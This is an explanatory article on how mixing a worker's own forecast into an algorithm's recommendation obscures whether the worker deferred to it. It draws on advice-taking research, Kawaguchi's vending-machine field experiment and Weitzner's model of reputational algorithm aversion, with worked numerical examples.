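# Obfuscated attribution: how mixing human input into an algorithm hides who is deferring to it

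## What does obfuscated attribution mean?

Obfuscated attribution means that nobody can trace a decision to the algorithm or to the person who made it, because the algorithm's advice already includes that person's input. It can arise wherever software makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to accept it, such as when a shop's buyer receives a suggested order quantity, a radiologist receives a suggested diagnosis, or a judge receives a risk score. As long as the software uses only its own data, a supervisor can compare the recommendation with the decision to see whether the professional followed it. Once the professional's own forecast goes into the calculation, the comparison is much less informative, because a professional who accepts the advice is partly following their own forecast.

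Firms have a good reason to mix human input with an algorithm. People often hold private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. For example, the buyer knows that roadworks will close the street next week, but the sales history does not include that. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), which develops tests for whether experts add anything an algorithm could not reproduce, argues that selective use of human judgement can improve predictions even where people do not beat the algorithm on average. Mixing may also make people more willing to follow the algorithm. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found that workers in a vending-machine business conformed more readily once the algorithm used their forecasts.

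"Obfuscated attribution" is a descriptive phrase, not an established research term. Economists and psychologists have studied parts of the idea under other names, such as advice-taking and reputation, but they mostly designed their measures for advice from an outside source.

### Deference, override and the blend

Deference means giving up one's own answer for the algorithm's when the two differ. A buyer who expects 100 sales and orders 100 units on the algorithm's recommendation is not deferring, because the two answers already agree. An override means keeping or choosing an answer that differs from the recommendation. A blended recommendation is computed from both the algorithm's data and the decision-maker's own forecast or judgement.

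With yes-or-no questions, deference and override are easy to tell apart. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who predicts one of two outcomes, so a worker whose private signal contradicts the algorithm must either follow the algorithm or override it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measures reliance just as clearly in an image-sorting job, by how often workers changed their first answer to match the AI's. But orders, prices and sales forecasts are quantities, so people can choose a number between their own and the algorithm's.

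Suppose a forecaster expects 100 sales and the algorithm, working alone, predicts 140. The firm's system averages the two numbers and recommends 120, and the forecaster orders 120. Did she defer to the algorithm?

The usual yardstick is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

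In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure in most of their experiments. Participants gave an estimate, saw some advice and then gave a second estimate. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the participant adopted it outright. The forecaster's order of 120 scores (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5, against the algorithm's own 140, and (120 − 100) / (120 − 100), or 1, against the blend. The same order therefore counts as going halfway or as complete compliance, depending on which number is treated as the advice.

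| Final order | Weight of advice against the algorithm alone (140) | Weight of advice against the equal blend (120) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 130 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 140 | 1 | 2 |

The doubling is arithmetic. If the person's forecast makes up a share *w* of the blend, the gap between forecast and advice shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size, and the measured weight of any given order grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *w*). According to earlier research that Logg and colleagues review, people typically move 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward advice. A forecaster who did that with the unblended 140 would order between 112 and 114. If she placed the same order after seeing the blend, her measured weight would be 0.6 to 0.7. Measured compliance can therefore rise just because the advice moved toward the person, which could explain a firm's report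 that its staff follow the new system more than the old one.

Researchers commonly trim values above 1 back to 1, as Logg and colleagues did. Under that rule, a forecaster who receives the blend, works out the algorithm's own number and orders 140 gets the same score as one who accepts 120. As *w* approaches 1, the advice approaches the person's own forecast and the denominator approaches zero, so the measure is undefined when *w* is 1. A blended recommendation is partly advice to oneself, which the weight of advice "cannot capture", according to Logg and colleagues. In an experiment comparing an algorithm's estimate with the participant's own, they therefore asked participants to choose between the two.

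A better formula would not settle whether the forecaster deferred, because people who treat the algorithm's advice differently could have placed the same order. One forecaster would have entered whatever number was on the screen, even 140. Another would have averaged 140 with her own forecast, so the blend only saved her the arithmetic. A third would have found anything up to 125 plausible but rejected 140 as absurd. The first deferred to the machine in any ordinary sense and the third did not, yet all three leave the same record: forecast 100, advice 120, order 120. They differ in what they would have ordered on seeing 140. An experimenter can estimate that, at least on average, by showing the unblended number to a random half of the staff, but ordinary business records contain no such comparison.

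### Where the human part enters, and whether anyone can get it out again

The model may use the worker's forecast, say 100, as an input alongside past sales, price and weather. The weight it gives the forecast can vary. The method in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* uses human judgement selectively, so an expert's view may shape the prediction in some cases and make no difference in others. A worker who knows only that the system "takes your forecast into account" cannot tell whether it affected a particular prediction.

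Averaging afterwards is simpler. In the example, the model produces its 140 without any human help, and a separate step combines that with the worker's 100. Someone who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with her own estimate, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.5, but people tend to give advice less weight than that. A system that averages for them corrects this without having to persuade anyone, although the best weight for a really good algorithm would be well above 0.5.

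A person can also change the algorithm directly, by editing its output or tuning the model. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes letting users slightly modify or select the algorithm as a common way to reduce their reluctance to use it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues study a firm whose managers monitor an algorithm's prices and can override them. A plain override obscures very little, since the algorithm's price exists before the manager changes it. The human input is harder to see when the edited figure goes to the next user as "the system's recommendation", or when the edit is to the model itself. For example, a planner who lowers the model's growth assumption in January may not remember in March why it recommends 120.

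How far anyone can undo the mixing depends on which figures the firm keeps. For a weighted average with a known weight *w*, the forecast and the blend are enough, because the algorithm's number is (blend − *w* × forecast) / (1 − *w*). In the example that gives (120 − 50) / 0.5, or 140, so the forecaster's input lowered the recommendation by 20. If one of these figures is missing, the calculation no longer has a single answer. Without the forecast, a blend of 120 with equal weights could have come from 100 and 140, 90 and 150, or 110 and 130. Without the weight, a forecast of 100 and a blend of 120 could also mean that the algorithm predicted 130 and the person's forecast got one third of the weight.

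A forecast's effect is harder to isolate when the forecast is an input to a complicated model. An analyst who has the model and all its inputs can rerun it with the forecast removed or changed and see how far the output moves. But the size of the change depends on what the analyst puts in the forecast's place, and if the model gives the forecast more weight for some products than for others, no single percentage describes the worker's share. The forecaster may also have seen last week's recommendation before writing down her 100, in which case some of the "human" input came from the machine. Even perfect records would show only what went into the advice, not which of the forecasters above was at the desk.

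### Who is unable to tell

Observer attribution is what a manager, client or colleague concludes about whose judgement a decision followed. In Weitzner's model, the manager sees both the algorithm's signal and the worker's forecast, and learns about the worker partly by comparing them. Where forecasts can take any value, he argues, the distance between the two is a sign of skill, because a skilled worker has more confidence to depart from the algorithm. A manager who sees the algorithm's 140 and the worker's order of 120 sees a distance of 20, but one who sees only the blended 120 sees no distance. This matters to workers with reputational concerns, the wish to be judged able by those who decide on pay, promotion or rehiring. Blending might not help these workers, because a manager who doesn't know that the system uses the worker's forecast may well conclude that she rubber-stamps its output.

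Almog points out that AI recommendations leave a durable, auditable trace because they are digital, whereas a co-worker's advice in a meeting is diffuse and hard to corroborate afterwards. By that reasoning, software that blends human and algorithmic input becomes harder to check, as advice in a meeting is, when nobody stores the separate inputs. If every input is stored, the blend remains auditable, at least by people who have access to the records and check them.

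Self-attribution is the decision-maker's own belief about whose judgement the decision followed, and it can differ from what observers believe. The forecaster who would have typed in any number may know that she did no thinking of her own, while her manager sees that the forecast and the order are close and credits her with judgement. Or the firm may have all three numbers on file, while the forecaster sincerely but mistakenly remembers having thought "about 120" from the start. Hiding the algorithm's number from managers would change only what observers can infer. Whether mixing also makes self-attribution less accurate is a psychological question that needs different evidence.

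Both kinds of confusion differ from not knowing where advice came from. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses. Some participants read that it was the average of other people's estimates, and others read that an algorithm had computed it from people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, and the label affected how much participants used the advice. But none of their own guesses had gone into the 163, so someone who moved from 150 to 163 deferred to an outside source, whatever she took that source to be. Even without a label, she would have known that the number was not hers. When advice includes a person's own forecast, even a complete and accurate label, such as "half your forecast, half the model's", can leave it unclear whether accepting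 the advice was deference.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the interest in giving people a say in the algorithm comes from a worry that they turn down good advice. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The name dates from 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast such things as the later success of business students and then choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. People who had watched it perform, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Later authors broadened the term. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, lists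 several competing definitions, including a tendency to discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical human advice. She found no aversion in her own experiment, in which people marked answers to economic questions from economists or chatbots. Across many studies of consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average effect of −0.21 on a standardised scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, and it varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace aversion to five mechanisms. Mixing human input into an algorithm could plausibly ease two of them, a desire for agency and a belief that certain experts know things algorithms do not.

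The opposite finding is algorithm appreciation, a greater willingness to use advice from an algorithm than from a person. In the 2019 photograph experiment, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from people. The current view is that both reactions occur, depending on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, covers more than 160 studies and some 80,000 participants. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. MIT Sloan gives predicting future sales as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. The forecaster with her 100 may be less receptive, because she has her own number and forecasts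 for a living, and Logg and colleagues found appreciation weaker in both circumstances. In their choice experiment, 88 per cent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own. The national security professionals they tested, who made forecasts regularly at work, heavily discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm.

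## Did workers follow the algorithm more once it used their forecasts?

They did, a little, but the company made no more money from it. In Kawaguchi's field experiment with a beverage vending-machine business in the Tokyo area, published in *Management Science* in 2021, workers mostly ignored an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock. Some followed it once it used their own sales forecasts. This could be because people accept advice more readily when they can't tell whose it is, or because the new advice was closer to what the workers already wanted to do. The experiment's stated aim was to find out whether using the forecasts raised compliance, not why.

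### How the algorithm chose drinks

*A study on modeling and optimization of item changes in vending machines* (Nemoto, 2017) describes how workers known as "route men" refill Japan's vending machines and swap the products in them. A machine has a limited number of columns, so a new drink must replace an old one. Deciding which drinks to carry is called the product assortment problem, and it is hard because nobody knows how well a new drink will sell at a particular machine until people there have had the chance to buy it.

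Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far, or try another in case it is better. Similarly, giving a column to untested lemon tea may mean selling a few fewer cans of reliable coffee this week, but it shows whether the tea sells well enough to keep for the rest of the season.

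Kawaguchi's algorithm automates this experimenting. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Kawaguchi works, the algorithm picks an assortment each week for every machine in an area. It then uses the week's sales to revise its estimates and picks again, until the season ends. This raised revenue in simulations. In the field, the algorithm could only advise, and a worker still had to change the drinks.

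A new product has no sales figures before its first week, so the algorithm needs a starting value. According to HKUST, the researchers asked workers to predict the sales of new products and built the predictions into the algorithm's initial values. There was some reason to think these predictions would be useful. Kawaguchi's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Economics*, had estimated that the people choosing products for a Tokyo vending network raised its expected revenue by 19.6 per cent over a baseline.

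A starting value works differently from a fixed share in an average, because its influence shrinks as sales come in. The simplest textbook version of such updating, which leaves out most of what a real assortment algorithm does, is:

estimate after *n* weeks = (*k* × starting value + *n* × average weekly sales) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *k* is the number of weeks of sales data that the starting value counts as. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that the lemon tea actually sells 40 bottles a week, but a worker expects it to sell 30. Without that forecast, the algorithm would have started from 50.

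| Weeks on sale | Estimate starting from the worker's 30 | Estimate starting from 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| 8 | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| 18 | 39 | 41 | 2 |

The worker's forecast hardly matters by the end of a long season, provided the tea goes on sale. Suppose the weakest drink already in the machine sells 36 bottles a week. If the tea's estimate started at 30, a program that always stocked the drinks with the highest estimates would leave it out and collect no sales figures for it. Months later the estimate would be unchanged, even though the tea would have outsold the weakest drink. If the estimate started at 50, the same program would have stocked the tea and kept it. Bandit algorithms experiment partly to avoid this problem, but a low forecast can still delay the experiment. So the effect of a worker's forecast might fade within weeks, or the forecast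 might determine whether the tea is stocked all season.

### What the workers did with the advice

On average, the workers didn't follow the algorithm's advice, even though they had an incentive to increase sales and the advice was meant to help them do so. Revenue didn't rise either, which HKUST attributes to workers not following the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the algorithm would have raised revenue if workers had followed it. Kawaguchi concludes that an algorithm's nominal performance can differ greatly from its actual performance.

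When asked why, the workers mainly blamed the extra work. This is believable, since swapping a product takes time at every stop on the round and the advice changed weekly. They probably minded the work more because much of the benefit could go to the company. When a worker tries out the lemon tea, the information can help the company for the rest of the season, but the worker does the lifting and bears any lost sales now. Kawaguchi lists "conflicts of interest" among the article's keywords. Still, the complaint does not rule out a concern about image. "Too much work" is an easy thing to tell a researcher, and a worker who disliked being seen to need a machine's help might well say it too.

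Integrating the forecasts raised conformity, the degree to which workers' product choices matched the advice. HKUST says that it encouraged workers "slightly" and that "some" of them followed, but gives neither a percentage nor a margin of error. The direction of the result is worth taking seriously, but HKUST's account doesn't show how much a firm could increase compliance this way.

Kawaguchi also found that workers adopted the algorithm selectively, avoiding high-traffic machines and concentrating on those with volatile sales. This makes sense for someone whose rewards depend on sales, because a bad choice of drinks loses the most money where traffic is high, and a worker's own experience is least useful where sales are volatile. This selectivity would also limit any gain in revenue, since workers were trying the advice where less money was at stake.

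### Who responded to integration

High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the algorithm's advice when it didn't use workers' forecasts. Once the algorithm used those forecasts, high performers were more likely than others to follow it, according to HKUST. This reversal is the experiment's most interesting result for anyone who suspects that pride or reputation is involved.

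Kawaguchi's article makes much the same point in terms of regret. In research on bandit problems, regret is the gap between what a decision-maker earned and what the best choices would have earned, so a worker with low regret is presumably a high performer. Delegation here seems to mean how much the company left product choices to the worker. The findings are below, and the two available accounts disagree about volatility.

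| Circumstance | Conformity to the advice | Effect of integrating forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher regret | Higher | Weaker |
| More delegation | Lower | Stronger |
| More work experience | (no finding given) | Stronger |
| Higher sales volatility, according to Kawaguchi | Higher | Weaker |
| Higher sales volatility, according to HKUST | Lower | Stronger |

Kawaguchi's version of the volatility result is probably right, because it comes from the article's own abstract and fits the finding that workers who adopted the algorithm concentrated on volatile machines. In either version, integrating workers' forecasts increased adherence most where workers were otherwise least inclined to follow the algorithm.

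Kawaguchi did not assign regret, volatility or delegation at random. These differences come from what the article calls "non-experimental variations", so they could have several causes. One may be wounded pride. A skilled, experienced worker whom the company trusts to choose the drinks has the most to lose by looking dependent on software, so she would gain the most from advice that is partly her own. High performers also tend to have better forecasts, so the algorithm probably improved more when it used theirs, and they may have followed it because it was better. Workers who already followed the plain advice had less room to change. Workers with a lot of discretion may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as seniority or the kind of route they have.

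### Did integration hide deference?

Hidden deference could have affected the workers themselves or the people watching them. For the workers, this depends largely on whether they knew that the algorithm used their forecasts. They knew that somebody had asked for their forecasts, but a company can ask for an opinion and ignore it. If nobody told them, they had little reason to feel that the advice was partly their own, unless they recognised their predictions in the list of drinks. The rise in conformity would then have to come mostly from the content of the advice or from having been asked. If they did know, hidden deference could explain the rise, but so could the satisfaction of having a say.

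HKUST's accounts don't make clear whether workers knew that the algorithm used their forecasts. HKUST recommends that managers incorporate workers' opinions and involve them in designing the algorithm, which suggests that the researchers thought of integration as something done openly. But that is advice to other companies, and it doesn't show what the route workers in Tokyo were told.

Integrated advice involves both asking workers for a forecast and using it. A worker who has just predicted the sales of six new drinks has thought about them more than usual, and may be more willing to try them whatever the algorithm does with the forecast. If only the workers with integrated advice had to make predictions, comparing plain and integrated advice cannot separate the effect of asking for a forecast from the effect of using it.

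Managers are a different case, because anyone with the recommended list and the stock record can see whether a worker followed the list. Integrating the worker's forecasts doesn't hide this, but it might hide whether the worker deferred to the algorithm, since the lemon tea could be on the list because of the worker's own optimism.

To tell whether a worker deferred to the algorithm, a manager would need to know what it would have recommended without the worker's forecast. If the recommendation is a simple average of two numbers, the manager can work this out with arithmetic. It is much harder with an algorithm that learns from sales, because the forecast affects which drinks go on sale, and therefore which sales figures the algorithm receives later. By week six, rerunning the program from a neutral starting value could require sales figures for drinks that were never in the machine. An analyst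 could estimate those figures with a model of demand, but a manager couldn't do so by glancing at the recommended list. The vending algorithm could therefore hide a worker's deference more thoroughly than an average does, even from someone with complete records.

However, that is a point about the algorithm and doesn't show that any worker cared. HKUST doesn't say in its accounts whether managers could see the algorithm's separate advice or checked who had followed it. In Weitzner's model, managers judge workers partly by comparing their decisions with the algorithm's advice, but the vending company had sales figures for every machine and may have judged its workers on those instead.

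The simplest explanation is that the advice moved toward the workers' own views. Suppose a worker expects four new drinks to sell poorly. The algorithm recommends all four, and she stocks one. Once it starts from her low forecasts, it recommends only that one, and she stocks it. Her conformity rises from 25% to 100%, even though she stocks the same drink in both cases. The new advice also requires three fewer product swaps, which would address the complaint about extra work.

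Kawaguchi's result for sales is only a weak check on this. The effects on sales were "largely similar" to those on product assortments, which suggests that some workers changed what they stocked rather than just receiving a list they agreed with more. But a worker may have done both, and the similarity does not show how much each contributed.

The first week of advice offers a better test, because no sales figures have come in yet for the forecasts to distort. An analyst with the program and the forecasts could work out each machine's recommended list with and without the worker's forecasts, then look only at the drinks on both lists. Integration didn't change the advice about those drinks. If workers who received integrated advice still stocked them more often than workers who received plain advice, closeness can't be the whole explanation. The comparison needs forecasts from both groups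 so that the analyst can pick out the same kind of drink in each. Kawaguchi's replication files are available from the journal, so someone could check whether the necessary data exist.

Later weeks would give a rougher test. If closeness explains the effect, the effect should tend to fade as sales figures replace the forecasts, at least for drinks that went on sale. A worker's feeling that the company had consulted her would not necessarily fade at the same pace, though it might wear off for other reasons.

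These calculations can't show what a worker believed about the source of the advice, or what she thought her manager could see. An experiment on those beliefs would have to vary separately whether the company asks for forecasts, uses them, tells workers that it uses them, and shows managers the algorithm's own list. It would first compare workers who receive the same recommendations but have different beliefs about how the company produced them.

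### Later field studies

There appears to be no direct replication of the vending-machine experiment, but the basic idea has reached the market. The trade publication Vending Times (2021) reported that 600 Inc., a Tokyo company, planned to bring a service called Vending Hero to 100,000 machines. The service combines past sales with feedback from route staff and automatically proposes which products to put in each column. A company on that scale could run a replication cheaply, but the announcement was about restocking and route planning and offers no evidence on whether staff follow the proposals.

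*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Kyung's South Korean study of delivery work, tested a related idea in a randomised field experiment. A "collaborative" form of algorithmic control increased riders' earnings and the intrinsic rewards they got from the work. This makes it more plausible that workers respond to how an algorithm manages them, but earning more and enjoying the job more are different outcomes from accepting a recommendation that contains one's own forecast.

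Arni and Körtner's (2026) field experiment is closer on one point, because it recorded people's own beliefs separately from the algorithm's predictions. Caseworkers in public employment agencies, whose prior beliefs were on record, received predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed. The agencies wanted more help to go to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs, but they put more effort into people with short predicted spells. So people can accept an algorithm's predictions and still not do what its designers hoped, and the vending workers' refusal to restock machines doesn't prove that they disbelieved the advice.

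The preference for experimenting should also be tested separately, since a route man might reject the lemon tea out of caution even if he has no feelings about algorithms. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with algorithms that favoured either trying new options or sticking with known ones, and studied how this interacted with participants' own preferences. A version for vending machines could hold the workers' forecasts constant and change only how strongly the advice favoured new products.

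*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), the largest vending study since Kawaguchi's, tested limits on overrides as a different way to use workers' knowledge. The experiment took place at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and some 4,000 products, where an algorithm decides how much stock to send. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. Unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95 per cent but also cut sales by 1.19 per cent. The two-override limit reduced inventory by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales, because workers picked better products to override. The gains were largest among experienced workers, for products with high incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing.

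The limited rule thus kept about two thirds of the inventory saving and avoided the lost sales, without mixing anyone's forecast into the algorithm. Each override remains a separate human decision that a manager can check against the original recommendation, so a company can use what its workers know without obscuring who decided what. The experiment varied the Chinese workers' freedom to refuse recommendations, so it doesn't show whether they would have followed blended advice more willingly. In a simulation, tailoring the policy to individual circumstances raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent.

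## Why would a worker avoid being seen to follow a better algorithm?

A worker who always follows the algorithm may look replaceable. A manager who can check each override against the original recommendation, as the limited-override rule at the Chinese vending retailer allows, can also use overrides to judge the staff. Staff who expect this have a reason to reject good advice now and then.

Weitzner models this idea mathematically in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (posted February 2024, last revised July 2024). Nobody in the model is biased or dislikes machines, yet low-skill workers override the algorithm even though they know it is better than they are. The model shows that reputational concern alone can cause algorithm aversion, but not that it does so in real workplaces. Evidence for that comes from experiments such as Almog's, in which freelancers relied on AI less when an evaluator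 could see how often they used it.

### Two kinds of worker and one algorithm

Weitzner suggests a company's treasury department as a natural setting. Suppose an analyst there has to predict whether cash flow will rise or fall next quarter, and the two outcomes are equally likely. She has private information, called a private signal, that points to one outcome. A high-skill analyst's signal is right more often than a low-skill analyst's. The analyst knows her own skill level, but her manager doesn't and initially considers high and low skill equally likely.

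The company also gives her an algorithm that predicts a rise or a fall. It is more accurate than a low-skill analyst and less accurate than a high-skill one. In Weitzner's numerical example, the low-skill analyst's signal is right with probability 0.55, the algorithm's with probability 0.60 and the high-skill analyst's with probability 0.62.

The analyst sees both signals and makes a forecast. The manager sees the forecast and the algorithm's signal and, once the outcome is known, reassesses how likely the analyst is to be high-skill. The analyst cares only about this assessment because her next wage depends on it.

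The manager revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Because the two kinds of analyst are equally common, the formula is simple here:

belief = *H* / (*H* + *L*)

*H* is the probability that a high-skill analyst would have produced what the manager saw, and *L* is the probability that a low-skill analyst would have.

Without an algorithm, the manager can judge the analyst only by whether she was right. A correct forecast raises the manager's belief from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.55), or 0.530. A wrong one lowers it to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.45), or 0.458. Both kinds of analyst therefore report their own signals honestly, since being right is the only way to look good. Their forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average.

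The algorithm ought to improve on this. When it disagrees with the analyst, a high-skill analyst should keep her answer and a low-skill analyst should defer to it. Average accuracy would then be 0.61, halfway between 0.62 and 0.60.

### Why efficient use cannot last

Suppose all analysts use the algorithm in this efficient way, and the manager knows it. Only high-skill analysts override the algorithm, so after an override the manager's belief that the analyst is high-skill jumps to 1, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

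An analyst who agrees with the algorithm does much worse. The manager's belief falls to 0.62 / (0.62 + 1), or 0.38, if the forecast is right, and to 0.38 / (0.38 + 1), or 0.28, if it is wrong. The 1 appears because a low-skill analyst would always match the algorithm. So every analyst wants to override the algorithm, even when her own signal agrees with it. She would then be predicting an outcome that she and the algorithm both think is less likely. Efficient use therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by behaving differently.

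The opposite extreme, in which low-skill analysts always report their own signals and ignore the algorithm, fails too. The manager would then learn nothing about skill from an override and would be back to judging analysts only by their accuracy, with beliefs of 0.530 and 0.458. With no reputational bonus for overriding, a low-skill analyst who disagrees with the algorithm would rather follow it, because she has a 0.551 chance of being right if she follows it and a 0.449 chance if she overrides it.

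### How often the low-skill worker follows

The only stable outcome lies between these extremes. Weitzner looks for equilibria in which a correct forecast always improves the analyst's reputation, which rules out cases where the manager ignores forecasts and analysts may as well guess at random.

In his model, a high-skill analyst always reports her own signal, because her overrides are more likely to be right than a low-skill analyst's, so she risks less by making them. A low-skill analyst never contradicts an algorithm that agrees with her, because overriding is less risky when her own signal supports it. The only remaining unknown is the probability γ that a low-skill analyst follows the algorithm when it disagrees with her signal.

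If she follows it sometimes and overrides it at other times, both choices must be equally good for her reputation:

*p* × B(override, right) + (1 − *p*) × B(override, wrong) = (1 − *p*) × B(match, right) + *p* × B(match, wrong)

Here *p* is the probability that her own signal is right given that the algorithm disagrees, which is 0.449 in the example. Each B is the manager's belief after seeing whether the forecast matched the algorithm and whether it was right. With accuracies *h* for the high-skill analyst and *l* for the low-skill one, the beliefs are:

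- B(override, right) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − γ)*l*)
- B(override, wrong) = (1 − *h*) / ((1 − *h*) + (1 − γ)(1 − *l*))
- B(match, right) = *h* / (*h* + *l* + γ(1 − *l*))
- B(match, wrong) = (1 − *h*) / ((1 − *h*) + (1 − *l*) + γ*l*)

The more often low-skill analysts follow the algorithm, the more impressive an override looks and the less impressive a match looks. Following therefore becomes steadily less appealing as γ rises from 0 to 1. A low-skill analyst prefers to follow when γ is 0 and to override when γ is 1, so she is indifferent at exactly one value in between.

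In Weitzner's example that value is 0.0148. When a low-skill analyst disagrees with the algorithm, she follows it about once in 68 cases. Putting 0.0148 into the formulas gives the manager's beliefs:

| What the manager sees | Belief if the forecast was right | Belief if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast contradicts the algorithm | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| The forecast matches the algorithm | 0.527 | 0.453 |

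Contradicting the algorithm earns an analyst slightly more credit, whether her forecast turns out right or wrong. But it also makes a low-skill analyst less likely to be right, and the two effects cancel out. The manager can't identify her by counting overrides, because she overrides the algorithm in 48.3 per cent of all her forecasts and a high-skill analyst does so in 47.6 per cent.

As a result, the company gets only about 1.5 per cent of the improvement in accuracy that efficient use of the algorithm would bring. Across both kinds of analyst, forecasts are right with probability 0.5854, compared with 0.5850 without the algorithm and 0.60 for the algorithm alone. Weitzner points out that a company might reasonably decide not to pay for such an algorithm, or might keep the algorithm and do without the analyst.

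The example is extreme because the three accuracies are so close. When high-skill and low-skill analysts are nearly as good as each other, being right earns little credit, so a low-skill analyst loses little by overriding the algorithm. If the accuracies were 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90 instead, she would follow the algorithm about 54 per cent of the time under the same equations. Average accuracy would be 0.793, far above the analysts' 0.725 without the algorithm, though still just below the algorithm alone. Low-skill workers would therefore still follow a better algorithm too rarely, but how rarely depends on the numbers chosen.

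Weitzner shows that much the same equilibrium arises without anyone choosing at random if some low-skill analysts have better information than others and only those whose information is above a certain quality threshold override the algorithm.

Weitzner also proves that low-skill workers override more when the algorithm is less accurate, even if it is still better than they are. One reason is that overriding a weaker algorithm is less likely to lead to a mistake. Another is that high-skill workers disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, so overriding it looks more like a sign of skill. He cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to follow an algorithm when its predictions were more uncertain. This is consistent with his result, but people who didn't care about their reputations would also rely less on uncertain advice. He also cites Angelova, Dobbie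 and Yang's finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though he accepts that some of those judges may simply have been making mistakes.

### What changes when the manager cannot see the algorithm's answer

One remedy is to show the algorithm's answer to the analyst but not the manager. Weitzner discusses this but gives no figures for it. The figures here are calculated from his assumptions and do not appear in his paper.

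The manager now sees only the forecast and the outcome, so he or she can't tell when the analyst has overridden the algorithm. The analyst can impress the manager only by being right. A low-skill analyst therefore follows the algorithm whenever it disagrees with her own signal, which raises her chance of being right in those cases from 0.449 to 0.551. A high-skill analyst still does better by following her own signal. Average accuracy reaches 0.61, the efficient level.

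| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Belief after a correct forecast | Belief after a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.458 |
| Manager sees the algorithm's answer | 0.585 | 0.534 or 0.527 | 0.462 or 0.453 |
| Only the analyst sees it | 0.61 | 0.508 | 0.487 |

The manager loses most of the evidence about skill. Low-skill analysts are now right with probability 0.60, almost as often as high-skill ones, so a correct forecast raises the manager's belief that an analyst is high-skill only from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.60), or 0.508, compared with 0.530 if there were no algorithm. To become 90 per cent sure that a high-skill analyst is high-skill, a manager would typically need about 220 forecasts with no algorithm and about 2,600 with a hidden one. This matters less for the forecasting job itself, where the two kinds of analyst now perform almost equally well,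 than for deciding whom to promote to a job with no algorithm.

Weitzner doubts that companies could keep the algorithm's prediction hidden. The data scientists who maintain the algorithm need to see what it predicts, and they usually aren't the people using it. A company that promised not to look would be tempted to do so later to find out which workers were skilled. Still, the basic result doesn't depend on his equations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, use a different model of career concerns and also find that letting people consult an AI privately can make their decisions more accurate.

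### When would blending hide as much?

A blended recommendation could in principle protect low-skill workers in the same way, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

Blending hides who is deferring to the algorithm only if the manager cannot see the algorithm's separate answer. If that answer appears next to the blend, the manager can compare it with the analyst's forecast as before. Overriding the algorithm still looks like a sign of skill, so the low-skill analyst has the same reason to fake an override.

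Hiding the algorithm's separate answer is not enough when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the system combines each analyst's own prediction with the algorithm's. It has no information about who is high-skill, so it gives every analyst's prediction the same weight, based on their average accuracy of 0.585. The algorithm's accuracy is 0.60, so its prediction gets more weight and prevails whenever the two disagree. The blend therefore always matches the algorithm's answer, and a manager who sees one has seen the other.

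If the average analyst were more accurate than the algorithm, the blend would instead use the analyst's prediction whenever the two disagreed. It would then always match her own prediction, so she would have nothing to defer to. Weitzner makes a similar point about a manager who collects the analyst's forecast before revealing the algorithm's. Both kinds of analyst report honestly, so the manager can't tell them apart and always follows either the analyst or the algorithm, whichever is better on average.

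Showing the blend as a percentage would reveal even more. With the example's accuracies, a system that combined the two signals correctly would give the likelier outcome a probability of about 68 per cent when the analyst agreed with the algorithm and about 52 per cent when she didn't. Anyone who knew how the system worked could therefore infer her input from the result.

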